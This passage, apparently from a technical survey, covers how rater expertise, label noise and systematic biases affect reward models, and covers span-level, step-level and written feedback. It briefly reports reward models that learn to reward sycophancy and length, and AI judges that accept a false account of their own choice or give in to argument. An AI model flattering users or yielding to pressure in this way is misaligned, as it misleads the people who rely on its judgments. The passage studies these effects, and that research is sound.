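The engineers' labels did not produce the best reward model for code on either benchmark. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because they asked the engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while both benchmarks test only correctness. The JudgeBench scores are also consistent with a test of just 42 pairs, in which case the engineers' labels would trail the general ones by only two pairs. Each group also labelled different prompts, so the table is more a comparison of whole datasets than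 of raters.

Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on all three subsets raised a policy's Arena Hard score from 62.4 to 87.0, compared with 80.7 using the older HelpSteer2 reward model. Specialist labels may have contributed to the difference, but the newer dataset is also more than four times as large, and its reward model started from an updated base model.

### Instructions, tools, time and pay

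Specialists usually work under different conditions from general raters. The company that supplied most of the raters for HelpSteer3-Preference based pay partly on expertise. A better-paid rater may also take more care, and an expert may need less time to reach the same judgment.

Liu and colleagues ran a useful experiment on conditions, because they kept the people the same. Their annotators labelled three comparable sets of pairs in different ways:

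- With only the conversation and the two answers in view, their labels raised the reward model's average score by 0.4 points.
- With a description of the task and guidelines written for each pair, the gain was 1.1 points.
- With the full protocol, which added search engines, AI assistants and rules for checking facts and code, it was 3.2 points.

Reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points before this labelling, so the first gain could be noise, but the third probably isn't. Better working conditions thus improved the reward model with the same raters. Raters may have spent longer on each pair under the full protocol, and the experiment does not separate the effect of that extra time from the effect of the tools. Neither HelpSteer project ran a matching test of expertise, which would give specialists and general raters the same pairs, tools, time and pay, and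 then train a reward model on each group's labels.

### Estimating how reliable a rater is

Developers who cannot choose their raters can try to estimate who is reliable. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, do this for chatbot users, who sometimes see two answers to their own question and pick one. Users know what they wanted, but they may click at random. Cai and Li take the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other, and assume that

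P(user picks the stronger model's answer) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1. If μ is 0.7 and a user picks the stronger model 60% of the time, the estimate of η is 0.5. An algorithm alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and updating the overall distribution, after which the developer keeps only labels from attentive users. Cai and Li report that this filtering improves the policies trained on the labels.

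The method needs a long history for each user. If μ is 0.7, an attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time on average. Over ten choices, about 17% of users who click at random will pick it at least seven times, but over 100 choices, almost none will pick it 70 times. The developer also needs a separate estimate of μ, because a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ at 0.6 or mostly careless with μ at 1. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ by having engineers or language experts label a few dozen examples.

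Attentiveness in this sense differs from expertise. A user who always prefers the longer answer will look attentive if the stronger model writes longer answers. A specialist who spots the stronger model's subtle errors will pick its answers less often, so the filter may discard the specialist's labels.

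## How label errors pass into the reward model

A wrong label does lasting harm only if other labels don't offset it. Careless clicks cause errors in both directions, which largely cancel out over a large dataset. But if raters share a preference for long answers, many labels are skewed the same way, and the reward model learns to treat length as part of what makes an answer good.

### Random errors shrink the signal

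Suppose careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and an accident reverses each label with probability q. By the same arithmetic as for mistaken reference labels, the probability that the recorded label favors A is

observed probability = q + (1 − 2q)p

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, model noisy preferences this way. Subtracting one half from both sides shows what the errors do:

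observed probability − 1/2 = (1 − 2q) × (p − 1/2)

If q is below one half, 1 − 2q is positive, so the answer that careful raters prefer still wins most of the recorded comparisons. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains that random label errors under this condition also preserve the ranking of candidate models by expected number of mistakes. With unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible reward model would rank every pair correctly even if 40% of its labels were flipped at random.

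The errors shrink the differences between scores, and they shrink large differences proportionally more than small ones. With q at 20%, a true preference of 90% appears in the labels as 74%, and the score difference that fits it under the Bradley-Terry model falls from 2.20 to 1.05. A preference of 99% appears as 79%, and its score difference falls from 4.60 to 1.35.

If a fraction q of labels is flipped at random, the better answer's average lead shrinks to 1 − 2q times its original size, while each label varies about as much as before. Random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so detecting the smaller lead takes about 1 / (1 − 2q)² times as many labels. Chowdhury and colleagues derive this factor for a noise-corrected version of DPO, and *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) gives the same factor for classifiers trained on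 crowdworkers' labels.

| Share of labels reversed | Labels needed, relative to error-free labels |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.56 |
| 20% | 2.78 |
| 25% | 4.00 |
| 30% | 6.25 |
| 40% | 25.00 |

Cutting the error rate from 25% to 20% is therefore equivalent to having 4.00 / 2.78, or 1.44, times as many labels. At the lower error rate, 100,000 labels are about as informative as 144,000 at the higher one, so a developer could pay up to 44% more per label for a critic or a better rater that achieved this reduction. A five-point cut helps more when the error rate is higher. Going from 45% to 40% is equivalent to having four times as many labels, while going from 10% to 5% is equivalent to having only 1.27 times as many. These figures are for pairs on which careful raters are nearly evenly split. On pairs where they would almost all agree, going from 25% to 20% is equivalent to having up to 1.69 times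 as many labels.

### Why better labels may barely raise accuracy

Suppose a reward model has to learn whether raters prefer answers that cite a source, and careful raters do so 80% of the time. If 25% of labels are wrong, the answer with the citation wins 65% of recorded comparisons. If 20% are wrong, it wins 68%. With only 25 labelled pairs that test this preference, the chance that most of them favor the answer without the citation is 6.0% at the higher error rate and 3.0% at the lower one. With 400 such pairs, this practically never happens at either rate. Better labels therefore halve the risk of learning the wrong preference when data are scarce, but barely change it when data are plentiful.

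Cutting random label errors from 25% to 20% should help about as much as having 1.44 times as much data, which is about half a doubling. Stiennon and colleagues gained about 1.1% in accuracy per doubling. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) compared four public datasets and found gains of 2.4% to 4.7% per doubling on the one that benefited most. At those rates, the cut in errors would add between half a point and two and a half points of accuracy. A test on 1,000 pairs could miss a gain that small, because its margin of error is nearly three points.

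Shen and colleagues also flipped labels at random. With 30% flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, depending on the dataset and the model, although the paper concluded that reward models were unaffected until 30–40% of labels were wrong. The predicted probabilities also moved towards 50%, as the derivation implies.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found a clearer loss in accuracy. A reward model scored 84.3% on RewardBench with the original labels, 80.4% when random labels replaced a quarter of them, and 75.7% when they replaced half. Random labels are right about half the time, so replacing half of the labels makes roughly 25% of them wrong. Accuracy fell most on reasoning and difficult chat questions and less on safety questions. An average over easy and hard questions can therefore understate how much cleaner labels help on the hard ones.

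Returns also diminish for the selected answers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judgment and trained much smaller models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The study then used the small models for best-of-n selection and measured how much the selected answers' scores from the large model improved at the best n. The improvement grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the relationship were exactly proportional, 1.44 times as many comparisons would increase the improvement by 2.0% at 10,000 comparisons and by 1.4% at 300,000. The trend persisted with simulated rater noise that changed 33.6% of the labels. The study added comparisons by adding prompts, so its curve also includes the benefit of more varied prompts, which cleaner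 labels on the same prompts would not provide.

### Systematic errors

An error is systematic when it depends on some feature of the answers. If raters add a bonus b for each extra word, the probability that they pick A becomes

σ(r(A) − r(B) + b × (words in A − words in B))

A reward model that outputs r plus b times the length fits these labels perfectly. More labels only make its estimate of b more precise.

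Small biases matter because policy training amplifies them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which covers biases caused by raters' working conditions, gives the example of raters choosing an answer 53% of the time instead of 50%. In the Bradley-Terry model, this shift is a score difference of only 0.12. But a policy that initially writes two such answers equally often will write the favored one 77% of the time after training with β = 0.1.

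Length is the best-documented case. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight skew towards longer answers in the preference data. In one experiment it cites, an AI annotator following a rule to prefer longer answers matched 57.1% of human choices on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. Some of this preference is legitimate, because longer answers often contain more useful information. To isolate the bias, *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses school mathematics questions, whose correct answers can be short or padded, and tests whether verbosity alone leads a reward model to prefer a wrong answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* also cites crude attempts to remove the link between length and reward, which lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled failures on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

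Confident tone is another source of systematic error. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists the preference for fluent but wrong answers as a common fault in preference data, and suggests fact-checking and expert labels as remedies.

AI labels can contain biases that the labeler's instructions discourage. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a Gemma model chose between answers using the written principles for Anthropic's Claude models, which discourage sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The reward model fitted to these choices still rewarded sycophancy. The researchers could see this because their reward model was a weighted sum of named behaviors, and they could prevent it by not allowing positive weights on undesirable behaviors. A standard reward model has no separate weight for each behavior, so it can't be inspected this way.

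### More accurate labels, worse reward model

An assistant with consistent biases can raise label accuracy and still make the reward model worse. Suppose raters label 1,000 pairs of answers, and in 200 of them the worse answer is much longer. The assistant helps raters find factual errors but tends to praise long answers.

| | 800 ordinary pairs | 200 pairs with a longer, worse answer | All pairs |
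|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, unaided raters | 75% | 60% | 72% |
| Correct labels, assisted raters | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| Correct rankings after training on unaided labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct rankings after training on assisted labels | 100% | 0% | 80% |

The last two rows show the limiting case, in which both kinds of pairs have plentiful labels and the reward model can distinguish them. The unaided raters make more mistakes than the assisted raters, but most of their labels are right on both kinds, so the mistakes cancel out. Most of the assisted labels on the 200 pairs are wrong, so the reward model learns the wrong order for those pairs. If all errors were random, raising accuracy from 72% to 80% would help as much as having 1.86 times as much data.

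Testing each reward model on held-out labels from the same raters would hide the problem. The model trained on unaided labels would match 72% of the held-out labels, and the one trained on assisted labels would match 84%, because it repeats its raters' bias. The bias would show up if accuracy were measured against independent reference labels, separately for pairs where the longer answer is worse. With few training labels, the assisted raters might still produce the better reward model, since the unaided raters' random errors would not yet have cancelled out.

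### The choice-blindness study

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how firmly raters hold the preferences they record and how many wrong labels a reward model can absorb. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. For four of the pairs, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected on the next page, described it as their choice, and asked them to justify it.

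Participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people noticed none. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the rejected answer instead, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised its accuracy. But only 21% of the justifications clearly drew on the swapped answer. Another 34.5% fitted the original choice, and most of the rest were too vague to attribute to either answer.

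The result suggests that many choices are weakly held, and that asking raters to explain a choice is a poor way to check it. It doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because participants recorded their choices before the answers were swapped, and an ordinary labelling page doesn't swap answers. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

Wu ran a similar test on 15 AI judges, most of them from 2024 and 2025. Each judge chose an answer and gave reasons, then received a message that calmly attributed the opposite choice to it. Nine judges accepted the false attribution at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0%. When the judges first gave only their choice, without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six judges still almost never accepted. But when the message correctly stated the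 judge's choice and argued that the other answer was much better, the median judge gave in 91.4% of the time. Such pressure matters most where people can argue with an AI judge, and less where the judge labels each pair in a single step.

For the reward-model experiment, Wu randomly swapped 0% to 50% of the labels on 160,800 training pairs from HH-RLHF. The table shows results for the 86-million-parameter reward model, the smaller of two.

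| Labels swapped | Loss of accuracy | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 0.15 |

The reward margin, the average difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, shrank much faster. It halved when Wu swapped 16.3% of the labels, or when he swapped 32.6% for a model with 2 billion parameters. The derivation for random errors predicts that the margin for nearly even pairs halves at 25%, between these two figures.

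Length also mattered more as the share of swapped labels rose to 30%. Wu's headline comparison, a rise from 0.16 to 0.39, exaggerates this because it mixes two kinds of correlation. The 0.39 is a rank correlation between scores and lengths, measured with 50% of labels swapped. Still, it shows that a reward model trained on labels that carry no information tends to rank answers by length rather than randomly.

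### How accuracy hides the damage

Accuracy ignores the margin by which the reward model scores the better answer above the worse one. A pair still counts as correct when that margin falls from 2.0 to 0.5, although the policy's incentive to produce the better answer is now much weaker. A smaller margin can also slow the policy's training.

Gains on some test pairs also offset losses on others, so accuracy changes less than the rankings do. When trained with 10% of labels swapped, Wu's smaller reward model ranked 11.3% of test pairs differently than when trained on the original labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these rankings might have changed even if the model had been retrained on the original labels. Errors in the test labels also make the measured drop in accuracy smaller than the true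 drop.

The effect of label errors depends on which pairs are mislabeled as well as how many. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the smaller model reversed 40% of its rankings, compared with only 23% when the swapped pairs were the 30% with the largest margins. AI judges also accepted a false account of their choice most readily on pairs with small margins, so uniform random swaps may understate the harm from realistic errors.

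Finally, Wu used the reward models to select the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. As the share of swapped labels rose, the quality of the selected answers fell, and when half the labels were swapped, selection did no better than picking at random. Yet the scores each model gave its selected answers kept rising with the number of answers it chose from. Wu measured quality with the reward model trained on unswapped labels, so the experiment could not reveal biases already present in HH-RLHF.

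### Correcting biased AI labels with a human sample

If errors are random and a developer knows their rate, the loss function can compensate. Chowdhury and colleagues replace the loss on each pair with

[(1 − q) × loss(recorded order) − q × loss(reversed order)] / (1 − 2q)

On average, the corrected loss equals the loss on error-free labels, though training still needs more data. In a test on writing positive film reviews, PPO reached an average reward of 0.99 with clean labels, 0.78 with 40% of the labels flipped, and 0.94 with the same noisy labels and the corrected loss.

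A single error rate can't describe a taste for length. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, instead measure the AI judge's bias on a small set of pairs that people have also labelled. Their main method modifies DPO:

1. Compute the average loss on the large dataset, using the AI labels.
2. On the small dataset, compute the loss once with the AI labels and once with the human labels. The average difference estimates the bias.
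3. Subtract this estimate from the loss in step 1, and train the policy on the result.

If the answers in the two datasets came from different models, step 2 gives more weight to the pairs that resemble those in the large dataset.

The correction is easier to see with a simpler quantity, the share of pairs in which the longer answer is preferred. Suppose an AI judge picks the longer answer in 70% of 100,000 pairs. On 2,000 pairs that people also labelled, the judge picks it 71% of the time and people 56%. Subtracting this 15-point bias from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 55% for the large dataset. If the judge and the people disagree on 19% of the shared pairs, this estimate has a margin of error of 1.8 points, compared with 2.2 for the human labels alone. If they disagree on 38%, the margin is 2.6 points, and the developer would do better to ignore the AI labels. Similarly, the error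 bound that Xia and colleagues prove implies that the correction needs fewer human labels when disagreement is rarer.

The bound also assumes that the human-labelled pairs cover the kinds of answers in the large dataset. For example, a judge's bias on long legal answers cannot be estimated from a sample that contains none. A second method directly estimates how often people would prefer the policy's answers to the starting policy's. It does not use the Bradley-Terry model and is less sensitive to errors in the weighting.

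In most of their experiments, Xia and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels and restored the correct ones for a fifth of the pairs. On summaries, the policy trained with their correction beat reference summaries 78.8% of the time, compared with 65.0% for ordinary DPO on the mixed labels and 80.4% for DPO on entirely correct labels. But the flips were random, so the experiments don't test the correction on the systematic bias it is meant for.

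Two more experiments used a real AI labeller, with a different model standing in for people. In the dialogue experiment, the two models agreed on 62.4% of labels, and the correction raised the win rate from 72.3% to 79.1%. Using only the stand-in's labels gave a win rate of 83.7%. The stand-in also judged the final answers. In the summary experiment, the two models agreed on 78.1% of labels, and the second method gained only 1.4 points, from 77.6% to 79.0%.

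None of these comparisons includes a policy trained only on the trusted fifth of the labels, so they don't show how much the AI labels contributed after correction. All of them train policies without a separate reward model, although the same subtraction would work on a reward model's loss. The correction assumes the human labels are correct, so the estimated bias would be too small if people saw the AI judge's verdicts before labelling.

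## Span-level and natural-language feedback instead of pairwise preferences

Even a correct preference label contains little information about why one answer is better. A choice between two answers yields at most one bit. If raters pick the same answer 90% of the time, each choice yields 0.47 bits. If a random quarter of the labels are wrong, each label carries at most 0.19 bits about the correct judgment.

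Suppose the prompt asks who first climbed Mount Everest. Answer A reads "Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay first climbed Mount Everest. They reached the summit in 1963. They climbed from the Nepalese side." Answer B reads "Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay, in 1953." The rater prefers B because the year in A is wrong, but the label doesn't record that reason. From this pair alone, a reward model could just as easily learn that raters dislike the detail about Nepal or prefer short answers. It needs many other pairs to separate these explanations. When the policy trains, the low score applies to all of A, so the two true sentences can become less likely along with the false one.

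A rater who marks each of the three sentences in response A as true or false provides up to three bits of information and shows where the error is. A rater who writes "The year was 1953" also shows why the sentence is wrong and how to correct it. The pairwise loss cannot use this extra information, so researchers have had to find other ways to train on it.

### Marked spans as separate rewards

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained a small policy to answer ambiguous factual questions from Wikipedia passages. Fifteen screened workers marked the errors in its answers, and the researchers trained a separate reward model for each type of error:

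- Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, judged for each part of a sentence between commas or semicolons.
- Incorrect or unverifiable facts, judged for each sentence.
- Missing information, judged for the whole answer.

The reward models for irrelevance and facts give +1 to a segment without an error and −1 to a segment with one. The reward model for missing information outputs a score, as an ordinary reward model does. Wu and colleagues trained it on 6,821 comparisons built automatically from the workers' corrected versions of the answers, so part of the richer feedback was converted to pairwise labels.

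PPO can use a reward at any token, not only at the end of the answer. The combined reward at token t is

r(t) = Σₖ wₖ × Rₖ(segment of type k that ends at t) − β × log(P(t) / P₀(t))

Rₖ is the reward model for error type k, and wₖ is its weight. Each type contributes only at tokens where one of its segments ends. P(t) and P₀(t) are the probabilities that the current policy and the initial policy give to the token, so the last term is the usual KL penalty, applied token by token.

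The main experiment used weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. If the reward models label every sentence of answer A relevant and only the second false, the three sentences receive rewards of 0.8, −0.2 and 0.8, and a completeness reward follows at the end of the answer. The negative reward falls on the sentence with the wrong year, which makes it easier during PPO training to link the penalty to the words that caused it.

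For comparison, the same workers judged all six pairs among four answers to each prompt, and Wu and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on those labels. Marking one answer in detail and labeling the six pairs each took about six minutes and cost $1.65 per prompt.

Human evaluators found that the policy trained on marked errors gave answers with fewer factual errors and fewer irrelevant passages than the policy trained on preferences. Its answers were more complete on 19.5% of 200 questions and less complete on 9.5%. But the evaluators were the same workers who had marked the errors for training, and they used the same error categories. When they compared overall quality, they rated its answers better on 30.5% of questions (61) and worse on 24.5% (49), a difference that chance could explain.

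Wu and colleagues ran a second experiment, on reducing toxic text, to isolate the effect of frequent rewards. An existing toxicity classifier supplied the reward either once for the whole text or after each sentence, with no new human labels. Average worst-case toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with the sentence rewards. Since the same classifier measured the result, the experiment shows that frequent rewards made the classifier's score easier to optimize, but it doesn't show whether people would find the text less toxic.

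### Step labels in mathematics

Labelling each step of a math solution is much like marking each sentence of a text. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 model-written solutions. People labelled steps positive, negative or neutral, and in most of the data collection they stopped at the first negative step. A process reward model learns to predict these labels, whereas an outcome reward model learns only whether the final answer is correct.

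Lightman and colleagues scored each solution by multiplying the process reward model's predicted probabilities that each step is correct. The highest-scoring of 1,860 solutions per problem was correct for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and math exams, with 100 solutions per question, the same method got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer.

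The two large reward models had different training data, so these results don't isolate the benefit of step labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore used the large process reward model as a labeller for smaller ones. They gave the same solutions three kinds of labels:

1. Each step is right or wrong, up to the first wrong one.
2. The whole solution is right only if the labeller accepts every step.
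3. The whole solution is right if its final answer matches the answer key.

The step labels produced the best reward model at every dataset size. They came from the same judgments by the same labeller as the labels in item 2, so their advantage comes from marking where the first mistake is. The labels in item 2 also did better than the answer key, which accepts solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

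Without an answer key, a rater has to find a mistake before calling a solution wrong, so labelling steps up to the first mistake takes little more work than judging the whole solution. With an answer key, a program can label whole solutions for almost nothing, and human step labels are much more expensive. Lightman and colleagues reduced the number of step labels needed by selecting wrong solutions that their current reward model rated highly, which they estimate made labelling 2.6 times as efficient. They did not train a policy with reinforcement learning, so they measured only how well the reward model selects answers.

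### Automatic step labels

Step labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) explains that a program can compare a final answer with a key, but no similar check exists for the intermediate steps.

One substitute is to estimate a step's correctness from what follows it. If a model reaches the right answer in seven of eight continuations from the end of step 3, but in none from the end of step 4, step 4 probably contains a mistake. The estimate can fail when a later step repairs an error, or when a correct step leads to a problem that the model can't finish. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a similar approach for agents that carry out tasks, where it is often unclear whether a single action was correct until the outcome is known. It also cites recent work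 that uses formal verification tools to produce the step labels.

Another method needs no step labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model reasons about a solution's steps and then predicts whether the solution is correct, and training rewards only the prediction. Judging the steps accurately makes a correct prediction more likely, so training can strengthen those judgments too. This argument holds only if the correctness of the steps determines whether the solution is correct and the model needs its reasoning to make the prediction.

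Step labels are also used outside mathematics. *BioPRM* (2026) provides a dataset of biological protocols and a verifier that judges each annotated step, names a type of error and judges the whole protocol. It is uncertain how well such evaluators transfer. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that existing process reward models usually fail on problems harder than those in two standard math datasets, and that language models prompted to critique each step do better.

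### Turning a comment into a better answer

A written comment can describe an error that no checklist anticipated, but it isn't a score. Human comments can help to train generative reward models, and they can also train the policy more directly by way of a revised answer. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, did this for summaries of Reddit posts:

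1. A model writes a summary.
2. A person describes its most important shortcoming.
3. A model writes five revisions that take the comment into account.
4. A model chooses the revision that best incorporates the comment.
5. GPT-3 learns to produce the chosen revision from the post alone.

With up to 5,000 comments, this worked about as well as training on human-written summaries, or better. The method depends on a model that can follow the comment. In a test that asked models to remove particular offensive words from a sentence, a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% for a 6.7-billion-parameter version.

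Human evaluators preferred the model's choice of revision to a randomly chosen one 56% of the time, only slightly better than chance. They preferred the longest revision 65% of the time, either because longer revisions covered more of the comment or because the evaluators favored length.

Scheurer and colleagues also combined comments with pairwise labels. They generated 64 summaries with the policy trained on revisions and selected one with a reward model trained on comparisons. Evaluators preferred the selected summaries to human-written ones 50.8% of the time, and the combination did better than either kind of feedback alone. Because it used both sets of annotations, its advantage doesn't show which format is the better use of a fixed budget.

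### Preferring the revision to the original

A developer can treat the revision as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one, rather than imitating the revision and ignoring the original. These two answers differ mainly in what the rater criticized, whereas two independently sampled answers usually differ in many ways.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to highlight passages they liked or disliked in a model's answer and to tick the reasons. The same model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. An answer with four disliked passages produces a chain of five versions and so four preference pairs, each with one targeted change.

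Annotators took 455 seconds on average to mark and compare a pair of answers, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds for a comparison alone. They had to read both answers closely in either case. The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on different kinds of pairs, and people compared the resulting policies. In the Elo ratings below, a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%.

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo rating |
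|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 1383 |
| Two sampled answers, ranked by people | 277 | 1465 |
| Original answer and its first edit | 277 | 1525 |
| Original answer and its final revision | 277 | 1612 |
| Every edit and the version before it | 1,303 | 1634 |

The 169-point lead over ordinary preference pairs corresponds to an expected win rate of about 73%. It is barely statistically significant, with a 95% interval from 4 to 247 points. Training on every edit was not significantly better than training on the original and final versions.

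Some of the lead may come from the model's ability to revise its own answers rather than from the human feedback. CH-Wang and colleagues did not test revisions made without the highlighted passages. The policies trained on edits also had an extra round of training on the final revisions, although that round alone did not improve the starting model. DPO could fail catastrophically on the edit pairs because they were so similar, so the researchers used another loss for them.

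### Reinforcement learning from text feedback

The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) orders training methods by how much of a critique they keep, from training on its full text to reducing it to one number. Training on the full text preserves the most information, but the model may learn to follow critiques even when they are wrong.

The policy also has to do well when no critique is available. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on attempts, critiques and revised attempts, then tested its first attempts at new problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts taught the model to use critiques but usually did little to improve its first attempts, so they tried two remedies.

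In self-distillation, the policy learns to give the revised answer directly, without seeing the critique. The strength of each update depends on

reward of the revised answer − average reward of the first attempts

If one of four first attempts is correct, their average reward is 0.25, so a correct revision gets a weight of 0.75 and an incorrect one gets −0.25. A common method instead subtracts the average reward of the revisions, which would leave no signal when every revision is correct, even though the policy still fails on most first attempts.

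The other remedy trains the policy to predict the critique of its own answer, in addition to ordinary reinforcement learning. Most first attempts at a hard problem fail and receive the same reward of zero, but their critiques describe different mistakes.

The table compares both methods with reinforcement learning from rewards alone. An AI judge scored the stories on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Task | Rewards only | Self-distillation | Predicting critiques |
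|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path (puzzles) | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (competition math) | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (stories) | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains were large on puzzles and stories like those in training but small on the math test. Self-distillation worked less well when Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a one-sentence verdict of correct or incorrect, so the content of the critiques mattered.

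A 235-billion-parameter model, not a person, wrote these critiques for an 8-billion-parameter policy, so the policy may have improved partly by acquiring the larger model's knowledge. Human comments might be less detailed or less consistent. The experiment shows that a policy can learn from text, but it doesn't test whether an hour spent writing comments is more useful than an hour spent choosing between answers.

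### Training critics on the revisions they lead to

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT on which critiques people preferred. A developer who wants critiques that improve answers can reward the improvement instead. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) defines a critique's utility as the probability that a revision based on it beats the original answer. The critic wrote four critiques of each answer, and the model that had written the answer revised it five times using each critique. An AI judge compared each revision with the original in both orders, counting a win as 1 and a tie as 0.5. A critique with seven wins, two ties and one loss in its ten comparisons has a utility of 0.8.

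Training a Llama-3-8B critic on utility raised its average score from 75.8% to 84.3%, with GPT-4 as the judge in the final test. Training the same model on an AI judge's preferences among critiques lowered the average to 72.9%. But revising an answer without any critique scored 72.6%, so most of a critique's measured utility can come from the chance to revise rather than from what the critic found.

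Human evaluators compared the utility-trained critic with three other critics on 200 answers. They first chose between the critiques, then between the revisions Llama-2-7B made based on those critiques. Some comparisons ended in ties.

| Compared with | Critiques: preferred / not preferred | Revisions: preferred / not preferred |
|---|---|---|
| The same model before training | 48.0% / 17.0% | 49.0% / 26.5% |
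| The same model trained on preferred critiques | 38.0% / 29.5% | 47.5% / 27.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 66.0% / 15.5% | 43.0% / 23.5% |

Evaluators preferred the utility-trained critic's critiques by margins of 8.5 to 50.5 points, but their preference for the revisions based on them was always about 20 points. On question answering, evaluators preferred critiques from the model trained on preferred critiques (40.0% to 32.5%) but preferred revisions based on the utility-trained critic's critiques (47.5% to 37.5%). That result covers only 40 answers, so the reversal could be due to chance. Still, the overall pattern indicates that people's preferences between critiques poorly predict which critique will lead to the better revision.

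Yu and colleagues found that critics trained on preferred critiques often wrote longer and more thorough analyses with vaguer suggestions, while the utility-trained critic gave steps that the revising model could follow. Exact instructions for rewriting a paragraph are useful to a small model, but a rater choosing between two answers may benefit more from evidence that the paragraph contains a serious error. Training on utility did make the critic a better judge of pairs. The one based on Llama-3-8B picked the better answer on RewardBench 77.6% of the time, up from 69.7% before training. Yu and colleagues did not test whether its critiques made human raters' preference labels more accurate.

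### Cost, agreement and density

Raters agree more when the task is concrete. Two workers in the study by Wu and colleagues agreed about relevance on 83% of sentence parts, about facts on 92% of sentences and about completeness on 85% of answers. They rarely marked exactly the same words, which is why the reward models work with whole segments. The annotators in the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, who could highlight anything they liked or disliked, showed almost no agreement on passages and reasons. They may not have disagreed, since each could leave out points the others would have accepted. In that case, a missing highlight can't be used to label a passage as good.

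| Format | Human cost | Agreement | What each judgment covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | 419 seconds per pair of long answers (CH-Wang and colleagues) | Kappa of 0.47 (CH-Wang and colleagues); 70% of choices (Scheurer and colleagues) | Two whole answers |
| Errors marked by type | Six minutes per answer, the same as for six pairwise choices (Wu and colleagues) | 83–92% for defined segments (Wu and colleagues) | A sentence or part of one, or the whole answer for missing information |
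| Free highlights with reasons | 9% more time than a pairwise choice alone (CH-Wang and colleagues) | Negligible on exact passages (CH-Wang and colleagues) | Any passage; about five per answer |
| Step labels | Similar to judging the whole solution when there is no answer key (Lightman and colleagues) | Raters had to match researchers on 75% of screening questions (Lightman and colleagues) | Each step up to the first mistake |
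| Written comment | Not reported separately | Not reported | The main shortcoming, in free text (Scheurer and colleagues) |

More concrete labels may also be easier for a reward model to learn. In the question-answering experiment, the completeness model ranked 70.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 57.2% for the model trained on overall preferences. However, the two models were tested on different pairs, and the completeness pairs may have been easier to rank because a program constructed them.

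Only the question-answering experiment by Wu and colleagues compares formats at an equal annotation budget, with the same workers, prompts and pay. That budget excludes the work of defining the error types, which a developer has to repeat for each new kind of task. The span study nearly matches the budgets, with 9% more time per pair of answers. The small-scale math experiment uses the same solutions for each format, but its labeller is a model. The experiments on reinforcement learning from text feedback and on training critics had no human labelling budget to match, and they used extra computation for critiques and revisions.

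### New ways to exploit richer feedback

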